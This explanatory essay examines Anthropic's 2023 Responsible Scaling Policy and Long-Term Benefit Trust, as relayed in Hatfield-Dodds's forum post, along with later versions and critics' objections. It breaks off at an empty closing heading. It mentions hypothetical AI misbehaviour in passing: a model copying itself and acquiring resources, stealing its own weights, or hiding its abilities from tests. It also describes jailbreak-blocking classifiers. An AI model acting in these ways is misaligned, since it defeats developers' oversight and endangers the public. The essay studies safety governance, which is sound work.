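# Zac Hatfield-Dodds's 2023 post on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust

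## What the post announced and who was reading

Zac Hatfield-Dodds published "Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy & Long-Term Benefit Trust" on 19 September 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about risks from advanced AI, and on its sister site for technical research, the Alignment Forum. He describes himself on the forum as technical staff at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude language models.

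The post described two ways Anthropic planned to govern itself. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. Under it, the company promises to adopt stricter safety measures as its models become more capable, and to pause if those measures are not ready. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who would, over time, gain the power to elect most of its board.

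Very little of the text is Hatfield-Dodds's own. He set the post up as a link to the company's website and opened with two italicized sentences, in which he said he was "delighted" that Anthropic had formally committed to the policy and introduced the Trust as an attempt to fine-tune the company's governance. Anthropic's announcement of the policy follows. He then briefly introduces an excerpt from a separate announcement, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which he suggests reading in full. The "we" in the body of the post is therefore the company, and most of what readers later disputed was company wording. Hatfield-Dodds later posted the remarks on the policy that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit, and in April 2025 he explained the policy himself on a podcast, Foresight Institute's *Zac Hatfield-Dodds* (2025).

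### What Anthropic claimed for the policy

The policy covers only catastrophic risks. The post describes these only as "large scale devastation", but version 1.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) defines them as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. People might bring this about by misusing a model, for instance to make a biological weapon, or a model might act on its own against its designers' intentions. Anthropic left misinformation, bias and toxicity to its other work. The word "directly" also excludes what a footnote calls "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role", which Anthropic considered important but out of scope. The policy would therefore not cover a model that disrupted the labour market, however large the damage.

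Anthropic loosely based the policy's structure on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous biological materials. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) is a numbered set of measures that must be in place once a model's capabilities reach a given level of danger. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. It admitted that the comparison with biosafety levels was limited. Pathogens at the top biosafety level already exist, but nobody had yet built an AI system that belonged at the upper ASLs. Anthropic therefore defined ASL-2 and ASL-3, promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, and compared the method to "building the airplane while flying it".

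Anthropic presented the levels as both a limit on training and an incentive to solve safety problems. If its models became too capable for its safety measures, it would have to pause training stronger ones until it solved the safety problem. Meanwhile, its researchers could use the strongest models from the previous level to develop safeguards for the next. A footnote adds that Anthropic has consistently found work with frontier models, the most capable ones of their day, to be "an essential ingredient in developing new methods to mitigate the risk of AI".

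That footnote matters because it is part of the case for a company that fears AI catastrophe to build very powerful AI. The LessWrong user kave asked for examples of research that both depends heavily on large models and does most to prevent risk. kave thought that interpretability (the attempt to work out what happens inside a model) does not need large models, but that Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and correct its own answers against written principles, probably does. kave asked whether Constitutional AI was the central example or whether there was a better one.

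Nobody in the thread answered. Hatfield-Dodds gave something like an answer in a different forum comment summarizing Anthropic's strategy. He wrote of training near-cutting-edge models to study where methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback succeed and fail, and how new capabilities emerge as models grow. Studying emerging capabilities does seem to require large models, because a capability that first appears at a certain size cannot be observed in smaller ones. But this is a reason to have access to frontier models, and it doesn't show that a safety-minded company must build them. Anthropic went further in the Trust announcement, writing that effective safety research depends on building frontier models and that commercial success helps pay for them. Neither announcement gives the examples kave asked for.

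The company also hoped that other leading developers would adopt similar policies, so that firms would compete to solve safety problems in a "race to the top". One commenter was skeptical and asked for a plausible story of how the race would go, with a historical case if there was one. The pressure on firms could come from customers, regulators, or a company's own wish to scale past thresholds that it mostly evaluates itself. The commenter thought the policy relied mainly on the wish to scale, but that the other pressures had a better historical record. In the commenter's view, the policy could do good without a precedent, but having one would change the odds of success.

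Anthropic assured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt the availability of its products. It compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before bringing a product to market. Testing comes before sale in both cases, but the analogy is weaker on who judges the results. An aviation authority certifies a new airliner, while under version 1.0 Anthropic ran the tests itself, with advice from outside experts, and decided what followed from them.

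Anthropic called the commitments its "current best guess" and an early iteration. Its board had approved the policy and would have to approve any change, after consulting the Trust. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, includes entries for version 2.0 in October 2024 and version 2.1 in March 2025. The main sections of version 3.4 cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports. The notes on safety levels, the centrepiece of the 2023 post, are now in an appendix.

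### Where the idea came from

Anthropic did not invent this kind of policy. In the company text, Anthropic thanks ARC Evals, a team that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The team was then part of the Alignment Research Center, founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, and is now an independent nonprofit called METR. In version 1.0, Anthropic described its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and credited both with advice on the tests for autonomous replication.

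ARC Evals published its own account on 26 September, a week after Anthropic's policy, so forum readers met the worked example before the general pattern. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an RSP specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on deploying or scaling until the protections improve. A good one should settle:

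- which observations would indicate that further scaling is unsafe;
- which protections are necessary to contain the risk;
- how the developer will catch early warning signs;
- whether it is prepared to pause if it cannot improve the protections quickly;
- how outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments, and how it may change them.

The page credits Christiano with much of the "intellectual content and design".

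ARC Evals meant the idea to appeal to people with very different views of AI risk. Those who wanted a moratorium on AI development would get a halt if tests found dangerous capabilities, and those who thought it too early to worry would see development continue if tests found none. Both outcomes depend on accurate tests, and ARC Evals conceded that the science was very new and might not yield reliable warnings without constant false alarms. It also suggested that developers leave themselves room to keep scaling, openly and as a last resort, if less cautious rivals posed an unacceptable risk.

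The team expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and wrote that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". It revised that paragraph in October 2023, after some readers worried that the page would seem to present RSPs as a substitute. A commenter on Hatfield-Dodds's post went further, arguing that self-regulation has a record of shaping the law, either by preventing it or by giving the state a template to enforce, and that a weak template would get in the way of an ambitious slowdown. The commenter ended by wishing that the document did not exist.

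The prediction that the policy would serve as a template has some support. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who later reviewed the post, thought Anthropic's policy had probably been a substantial catalyst for similar policies. He cited the frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the commitments that many companies made in Seoul, and SB 1047, a California bill requiring written safety protocols. These examples don't establish whether stricter rules would have arrived without Anthropic's policy.

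In the summer of 2023, the US government was already relying on voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 21 July the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), these included new security testing, watermarks for AI-generated audio and images, public reports on what systems can and cannot do, and the treatment of model weights as core intellectual property. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, a week before the post. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls the commitments a bridge to government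 action and mentions an executive order in preparation.

Anthropic said in the post that its ASL-2 measures, which covered existing models, overlapped significantly with the White House commitments it had made in July. Both include the promise about model weights. The policy therefore added rather little for the version of Claude that people were using in September 2023. Its main additions were promises about models that did not exist yet and regular tests to detect when one was close.

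### The company law behind the Trust

A corporation's board of directors selects and supervises the chief executive and the other leaders, who hire and manage the employees. Ordinarily, stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, which gives directors good reason to put stockholders' returns first.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against that benefit and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so advances the stockholders' interests.

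However, the public cannot enforce the balance. Under the Delaware Code, the intended beneficiaries have no claim on the directors, and in a company not listed on a stock exchange, only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over it. Anthropic said it created the Trust to address a similar gap, since the law permitted directors to consider the public but did not make them answerable to it. The Trust's five trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years. Christiano, who was behind much of the RSP idea, was one of the first five trustees, and the board had to consult the Trust before changing Anthropic's RSP.

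Hatfield-Dodds's excerpt kept the trustees' names, their one-year terms and the four-year promise. It left out how the Trust works, including the special shares that give the Trust its power and the rules under which stockholders could change that power without the trustees' consent. A crosspost on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do the most good they can with their money and careers, included the full Trust announcement. The longest discussion of the Trust was on LessWrong, where readers had to follow a link to find the most important terms.

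### The discussion

Hatfield-Dodds's post drew about 26 comments, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The crosspost drew four, one of them an automatic summary. Many of the LessWrong comments are both friendly and suspicious. One cheers Anthropic's "great security commitments" but then calls them "merely aspirational", without a timeline or accountability.

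The debate soon continued in separate posts. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), an index page on the forum, lists a mid-October defence by the user evhub, "RSPs are pauses done right", which received 164 points to the announcement's 90. The user simeon_c criticised the whole approach in "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". Greenblatt's review came later, when other companies had policies to compare. He called the release of Anthropic's policy an important change in AI safety and thought its rivals' policies and governance were substantially worse, but he found the company's presentation of the policy misleading and had serious doubts about the Trust.

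Readers repeatedly asked whether Anthropic had set its danger thresholds in the right places and whether its tests would detect a model that crossed one. They also asked what would make the company stop if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, given that Anthropic's own board could rewrite the policy. Finally, they asked whether the trustees had enough power to intervene if the board chose badly.

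## How the AI Safety Levels worked and what readers questioned

The AI Safety Levels are sets of precautions, but Anthropic also used "ASL-3 model" as shorthand for a model dangerous enough to need the ASL-3 precautions. A model's level depends on how much danger it adds beyond what people would face without it.

### The four levels

ASL-1 covers models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a 2018 language model or a program that only plays chess, and requires no precautions. ASL-2 covers models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities. For example, a model might give information about weapons that a search engine would also find, or that is hard to find elsewhere but too unreliable to use. Anthropic thought Claude 2 gave the first kind of information and sometimes the second.

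A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with having only search engines and textbooks. It also reaches ASL-3 if it shows low-level autonomy, meaning early signs in the lab that it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

Anthropic also counted abilities that a model did not have yet but could gain for less than 1% of its training cost. If a model cost $100 million to train, the company had to consider what someone could get it to do with just under $1 million of extra training, better prompts and added software tools. Training Claude to refuse harmful requests therefore did not affect its level, because Anthropic accepted that a thief with the weights could almost certainly remove that training within the 1% budget.

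Anthropic offered only guesses about what would make a model ASL-4. The model might be the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks. It might be able to replicate and gather resources in the real world indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Or its weights might massively boost a malicious AI programme.

Because the levels measure added risk, a model could move down a level if defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find. Anthropic excluded other companies' models from that baseline, since otherwise each company could use the others' models to excuse its own. In a related forum discussion, a reader still objected to the clause about information. The reader argued that a search engine may record who looks up bomb instructions and pass the record to the police, so a model that gives the same instructions privately can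 make people less safe even though it reveals nothing new. The objection seems right, and version 1.0 has no provision for it.

### What ASL-3 required

Containment Measures address the danger of merely possessing a model, and Anthropic promised to have them in place before training a model at the relevant level. Deployment Measures address the danger of customers or Anthropic's own staff using a model.

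For ASL-3, containment mostly meant security against theft. Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to get past even simple measures to stop it stealing its own weights, or to survive in the real world if it did. The company worried more about theft by people, and wanted security strong enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to succeed and a state would have to spend heavily. It would also limit knowledge of its training techniques to staff who needed it.

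The main Deployment Measure was red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to see what harm they can make it do. World-class specialists would spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic, and Anthropic could deploy the model only if they failed to get significant help towards a catastrophe. The topics had to include cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The specialists would attack the model with its refusals and misuse filters switched on, so the safeguards did count at this stage. They also had to test every form in which Anthropic offered the model. Anthropic conceded that a model with downloadable weights might never pass, since users could train the safeguards away.

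Other Deployment Measures included detecting misuse automatically, keeping inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, and monitoring Anthropic's own use for unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world. Anthropic also promised to fix newly found weaknesses promptly, for example within half the time in which someone could realistically use them to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic wrote that these measures applied to producing any ASL-3 output, "externally or internally". A commenter asked how anyone could red-team an ASL-3 model before producing ASL-3 outputs, but nobody replied. The rule is circular if taken literally, but version 1.0 also lists red-teaming among the internal uses that staff must log and monitor, so Anthropic evidently meant to allow it. In version 2.0, according to the changelog, Anthropic gave safety testing and internal use separate rules based on access controls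 and monitoring, and kept intensive red-teaming as the condition for general release, which removes the circularity.

### The test cycle and its arithmetic

Anthropic could not test a model continuously because serious tests take time and often require extra training. It therefore designed warning-sign evaluations meant to trigger slightly before a model becomes dangerous. It promised to run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

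Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. If a new technique halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance, a model trained with it counts as having used twice its actual computing power. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from a model's performance, such as how well it predicts text it has not seen.

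Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so if real concern begins at an effective compute of C, the tests should trigger at C/6. In the worst case, a model is just below C/6 at one test and triggers nothing. The next test comes after a fourfold increase in effective compute, at about 0.67C, and triggers while the model is still short of C. Training could continue while the tests ran, as long as effective compute grew by less than another factor of 1.5.

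If tests came only after every eightfold increase, the same model's next test would come at about 1.33C, when it was already dangerous. Any interval longer than sixfold carries this risk.

The calculation assumes that capabilities grow fairly smoothly and that the tests reveal what a model can do. If a dangerous ability appears suddenly, the previous test may show no sign of it. If poor prompting hides some of a model's ability, the tests might trigger at C/3 instead of C/6. A model just below C/3 would then go unnoticed until 1.33C, even with tests at the promised interval.

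In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found weaknesses in the testing. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Some tests had lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step. In one domain, the company had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it had no way to predict a buffer with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly with scale.

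*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic's forum post from that month, disputed Anthropic's claim that it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. An Anthropic employee replied that the company had underestimated them significantly, but that they were too far below the thresholds for it to matter. The critic also thought that better testing would probably not have shown the models crossing the thresholds. So the testing failure was probably harmless in that round, but the sixfold buffer was partly an aspiration.

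Another reader was unsure what Anthropic should do if its researchers saw a 10% chance that the next fourfold increase in effective compute would trigger ASL-3. A second participant thought this was an engineering problem because more sensitive tests could make an early warning as likely as Anthropic wanted. Version 1.0 of the policy left the decision to judgement. Anthropic planned to give its executives and board non-binding forecasts of each model's capabilities.

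### After a test triggered

If the next level's Containment Measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If not, it would pause and investigate. Version 1.0 had four branches:

- 2a: The tests were too cautious and the model is not close to the next level. Anthropic writes new tests and updates the policy before training resumes.
- 2b: The model is close to the next level. Training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its Containment Measures in place.
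- 2c: The model has already passed into the next level during training. Anthropic immediately locks down the weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive, decide whether to delete them.
- 2d: A model already on sale turns out to be able to pass the tests after all. Anthropic stops supplying it to new customers, looks for emergencies among existing uses, and adds the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving those customers.

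Branch 2a gives Anthropic considerable discretion because the company decides whether its own alarm was false. A rule like this is hard to avoid if the tests are deliberately oversensitive.

A commenter asked about situation 2d, in which Anthropic is fairly sure that a model is ASL-2, businesses build critical systems on it, and months later it proves more dangerous in a way that nobody knows how to fix. An Anthropic employee replied that this was unlikely and that the company would try very hard to avoid it, partly because withdrawing a model "would suck". Asked why it was unlikely, the employee said that Anthropic had deliberately set conservative thresholds. The first models to reach them should not pose serious risks without better fine-tuning or software to help them act as agents, and Anthropic would check for such improvements every three months. The company could probably also reduce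 many risks by retraining the model or filtering its inputs and outputs.

This is a reasonable answer for a model that stays on Anthropic's servers, where the company can change the filters quickly, but it does not help if someone has already stolen the weights. The employee also admitted having thought more about autonomous replication than about biological weapons, the risk that later brought a Claude model close to ASL-3.

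### The autonomy test

The test for autonomous replication was the most precise part of the policy. Anthropic wanted tasks that were simpler steps towards a model surviving by itself in the real world, each of which would take a human expert about two to eight hours. It listed five placeholder tasks involving software engineering, simple hacking and modifying a small language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, with a budget of about $1,000 per try, and met the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

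Anthropic deliberately set a low bar of one success in ten tries, reasoning that developers could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. If the tries are independent, such a model passes a task with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A model with a 10% success rate on all five tasks would meet the threshold of passing at least three about 77% of the time.

Version 1.0 of the policy describes early signs of self-replication ability "as defined by" a 50% success rate on the listed tasks. A commenter asked Anthropic to refer to the capabilities behind the tests instead of the particular tasks, so that nobody could argue that a model was safe by definition because the company's tests had failed to bring out the behaviour. The request drew no reply in the thread, but it was a good one, because test results are only evidence of an ability, and a model that fails the tests may still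 have it.

The wording later caused confusion. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the critic accused the company of treating its official ASL-3 threshold as a mere "yellow line" when it tested Claude 3 Opus. An Anthropic employee explained that a yellow line was the score above which the company could no longer rule out the dangerous capability. Another participant reread the text and concluded that the threshold meant half of all tasks of the relevant kind, with the five listed tasks as examples. On that reading, Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy, and the critic withdrew the accusation.

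That participant nevertheless thought the five tasks made a poor early warning. If they are a fair sample, a model that can pass exactly half of all such tasks has an even chance of passing two or fewer of the five, which would not trigger anything. The generous rule of counting one success in ten as a pass offers some protection, but nobody had shown that this was equivalent to a factor of six in effective compute.

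A more hostile commenter had understood that development would stop at autonomous replication, and complained that Anthropic had made this level "a floor" rather than a ceiling. The commenter objected that the company would continue past a potentially catastrophic level with security that at least one state could probably defeat. They estimated that the chance of leaking an irreversibly catastrophic system was probably at least 0.1%, and perhaps at least 1%, but did not explain either figure.

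Nobody in the thread replied to this directly. In version 1.0, Anthropic set ASL-3 at early signs of replication in a lab where nobody tries to stop the model, and expected to put real-world replication at ASL-4. So the ability that triggered ASL-3 was weaker than the commenter feared. But the commenter was right that Anthropic intended to continue past ASL-3, and that the ASL-3 measures would not reliably keep out a determined state. In version 2.0, Anthropic moved further in the direction the commenter disliked by turning the autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, required ASL-3 safeguards.

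### Risks that did not fit the scheme

Another reader doubted that misuse and autonomy belonged in the same framework. They thought misuse was fairly easy to detect and address, but that nobody understood how autonomy emerges well enough to put probabilities on it, and that an advanced agent might evade the tests. Nobody answered this either. Anthropic shared part of the worry, warning that a misaligned ASL-4 model might know enough to hide its abilities. But the commenter was probably too optimistic about misuse. Anthropic described "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of its misuse testing, including which attacks to worry about and how much extra risk is too much.

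A reader also worried that a careless AI developer who meant no harm could use Claude to improve its own systems. This would bring dangerous AI closer without anyone misusing Claude in the policy's sense or Claude acting on its own. This comment also went unanswered. The closest passage in version 1.0 is a guess that ASL-4 might include models whose weights would greatly help a malicious AI programme, which does not cover a careless one.

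Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in version 2.0, reasoning that rapid advances could outpace its ability to assess new risks. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. The commenter had identified a real gap, but a moderate boost to a careless competitor would still fall well short of the new threshold.

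### How the levels fared

Thirteen months after the original scheme, Anthropic's version 2.0 dropped the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic said the old schedule had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required itself to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. This largely answered the objection about safety by definition, because failing a test was no longer enough for a model to count as safe. But the new policy was less precise, and one forum user, who had never thought version 1.0 very binding, still missed its attempt to tie the company's response to specific results.

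In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time, for the release of Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but its rules required the higher protections whenever it could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. By then the misuse threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

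The evidence appears in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's previous model, on some tasks that stand in for steps in making such weapons, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside red-teamers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from anything they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, launched alongside Opus 4, had improved less, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2.

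These results justify caution, but they mostly show that Opus 4 was better than earlier models, not that it could help a novice build a weapon from start to finish. Anthropic withheld the details of the attacks it was most worried about, so outsiders could not judge how close the model was to doing that. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had also decided to give its next top model the extra protection whether or not it had shown that the model needed it. The episode is therefore better evidence that Anthropic could prepare safeguards in time than that its tests would catch a dangerous model.

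The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, language models that monitor inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's protections. Testers found a few that might work, and the company said it had identified fixes for them. Anthropic also described more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Because the weights are very large, stealing them would take a long time, giving the company a chance to notice. The deployment safeguards were narrower than the 2023 plan, which had also required red-teaming for cyberattacks.

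By early 2026 the thresholds had become hard to apply. In February Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Later that month it rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0, which ended the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund call the new version the most significant update so far.

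In Appendix B of version 3.4, Anthropic says that specific lists of controls for future capabilities had proved "overly rigid". It still uses ASLs to describe protections already in place, including those first activated for Opus 4. For future models, it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about risk. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing the model's weights. Filters and security would probably be part of that argument, but Anthropic does not fix the list of controls in advance.

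This approach is easier to defend as engineering than the 2023 scheme, which required the company to guess the right precautions for models that nobody had built. But it is harder to check, because competent people can disagree about whether an argument is strong enough, whereas an auditor can see whether a company has a particular control. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* pointed out this problem in 2024, when Anthropic first loosened its lists, and called for strong outside auditing because the chief executive and one other official were making most of the decisions. Anthropic now acknowledges that developers may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties overseeing all the leading developers should decide which arguments are adequate.

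## Whether the policy bound Anthropic to pause

In the announcement that Hatfield-Dodds posted, Anthropic wrote that the ASL system "implicitly requires" it to pause training temporarily if its models advance faster than its safety procedures. Anthropic used firmer wording in version 1.0 of the policy, where it wrote in bold that following the system "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" or delay deploying new models whenever it cannot comply with the procedures for the relevant level. Scaling includes better algorithms as well as more computing power, so the company could not avoid a pause by training more efficiently.

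Neither text sets a length for the pause. It would end when the safeguards were ready, which might take a week or several years. It could also end if Anthropic changed its mind about which safeguards were necessary, and most of the later argument was about that possibility.

### What could hold the company to its promise

Anthropic promised a set of procedures to ensure "verifiable compliance" with the policy, but an outsider could verify rather little.

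| What Anthropic promised in version 1.0 | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|
| The board approves every change after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic updates the public document before the change takes effect | The new text, but not the advice or the discussion |
| A Responsible Scaling Officer reports to the board and the Trust every quarter and notes any failures | Nothing, unless Anthropic publishes the reports |
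| The company manages its plans and finances so that it can support a pause | Very little while the company was private |
| Staff can report breaches anonymously by the time the company reaches ASL-3 | Nothing, unless someone speaks publicly |
| Anthropic publishes test results after releasing a model, where possible | The results it chooses to publish |

The policy was voluntary, and no outsider could enforce it. The officer responsible for it was an Anthropic employee. The board could insist on a pause, but customers, rivals and the public could not. Anthropic suggested outside audits for ASL-4, but in a sketch that it expected to change.

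The financial promise matters because a company that cannot afford to pause probably won't. Anthropic planned to keep supplying its existing models during a pause, so it would still have some income. However, its rivals would be releasing better models, and the cost of pausing would grow every month.

### The ways out

Anthropic could loosen the policy through the ordinary update process, in which the Trust had no veto. The company expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a new level or slightly changing the tests.

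The policy described only one situation in which Anthropic might substantially loosen the restrictions, an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, which AI could help to stop. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. An American competitor with weak safeguards would fall far short of this description.

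Anthropic also seemed to reject competition as an excuse in the footnote that excludes other companies' models from the risk baseline. It wrote that if those models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." Although the footnote is about safety levels, the same principle applies to pausing.

Anthropic left METR's suggested exception for reckless competitors out of version 1.0 but included something like it in the second version. Under that version, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic would then add little to the danger. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

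### The dispute over security

If Anthropic paused, security was a likely reason, because the company had to protect an ASL-3 model against theft before training it. The commenter who called the security commitments "merely aspirational" pointed out that the appendix describes what "labs should" do and gives no dates. Another reader replied that Anthropic had a fairly strong deadline, since it had to finish the work before scaling to models that passed its ASL-3 tests.

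The first commenter was not persuaded. They thought Anthropic had not yet implemented all of the ASL-2 measures and was not promising to implement all of the ASL-3 ones in time. One of the few measures outsiders could see was a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report security flaws. The ASL-2 list mentions bug bounties, and the commenter said Anthropic did not have one.

The text supports the reply about timing, and even in the appendix, "we commit to the following security themes" comes straight after "labs should". But the appendix gave themes rather than specifications. Anthropic called it a high-level preview and promised a fuller list later, so although the deadline was real, outsiders could not tell exactly what was due.

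In the month that Anthropic activated ASL-3, version 2.2 of the policy took effect and dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that many would-be weapon makers were more likely to get unrestricted access to a model by jailbreaking it than by stealing it, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea of RSPs and later led the redesign of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that there was confusion inside the company about the security standard. Some people believed that even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which he thought was unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met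 even without some of its new controls. The company may have been right to exclude insiders from the standard, but if its own staff disagreed about what the standard was, outsiders had little chance of judging whether it had met the deadline.

### What would drive a "race to the top"

Three years later, Amodei answered the commenter's question about incentives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asked them to say so to the companies they had turned down. Once a few had done this, he wrote, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He thought customers and the media sometimes had a similar effect.

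Competition for recruits, which the commenter had not mentioned, is a plausible mechanism, though Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies. It should work best for practices that are easy to copy. A rival that copies a pause loses months of progress and the chance to gain on the company that paused, so job candidates would have to care a great deal about pauses to make copying one worthwhile. Amodei also acknowledges a tension in the strategy, since Anthropic has more influence over others when it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field.

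### Greenblatt's objection

Greenblatt reviewed the post around the end of 2024, when Anthropic was on the second version of its policy. He thought the sentence about an implicit requirement to pause might be technically true. But he thought people had taken it to mean that Anthropic would pause until its safety measures were good enough, and he did not expect Anthropic to do so.

He had three main reasons. Anthropic could rewrite the policy to require less, so it had to pause only until it changed the rules. It had made no commitments for ASL-4, where he thought existential or near-existential risks became plausible. And it had described the ASL-3 protections vaguely, without a credible, independent process to check that the remaining risk was low.

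Greenblatt was not demanding that Anthropic pause regardless of what its rivals did. He thought that continuing without adequate safeguards would probably be good overall if Anthropic really was more responsible than its rivals, which he tentatively believed. He objected that the company and its employees gave a different impression. He suspected that many employees had not thought the question through, and he wanted the leadership to tell them how likely the company was to abandon its commitments in order to stay competitive.

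Greenblatt considered several objections to his view. One was that most people do not expect AI to threaten human existence soon, so they might reasonably see a departure from safe practice as an edge case. He replied that Anthropic itself thinks such AI is reasonably likely to arrive soon. Another was that the commitments would hold if other companies adopted similar ones, so Anthropic was not to blame if competition led it to break them. He thought this might be true, but that Anthropic could say so. He had more sympathy for the objection that complete candour would hurt a relatively good company and help worse ones, but he still thought Anthropic should avoid substantially misleading statements and make sure its employees understood the situation.

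He was harsher about Anthropic's competitors. xAI, Meta and DeepSeek had no public safety policies at the time. Google DeepMind had listed dangerous capabilities and security levels but had not committed to a particular level for each capability. OpenAI had a trial framework, but he thought its security requirements were inadequate and did not expect the company to follow the spirit of the framework if powerful AI arrived soon.

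### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic promised to define each level in advance so that its rules would stay ahead of its models. In the announcement, the company said it would write its ASL-4 safety measures before it reached ASL-3. It promised somewhat less in the detailed provisions of version 1.0, where it committed to defining the capabilities that would make a model ASL-4, and the tests that would warn of them, before training an ASL-3 model.

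In version 2.0 of the policy, released in October 2024, Anthropic replaced model levels with separate capability thresholds, each with its own safeguards. In version 2.1, released on 31 March 2025, it dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance. It explained that the thresholds did not fall naturally into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It activated the ASL-3 protections less than two months later.

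Anthropic had done part of the work by then. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also set separate thresholds for automating entry-level AI research and for dramatically speeding up AI progress. But by Karnofsky's account, the policy still gave little detail about the ASL-4 and ASL-5 standards. Greenblatt's criticism therefore remained largely valid.

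Anthropic published and explained the change, so it followed its own procedure. But a promise with a deadline is worth much less if the company can withdraw it shortly before the deadline. Anthropic still opened version 2.1 by describing the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and it used the same words in version 2.2.

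### Version 3.0 and after

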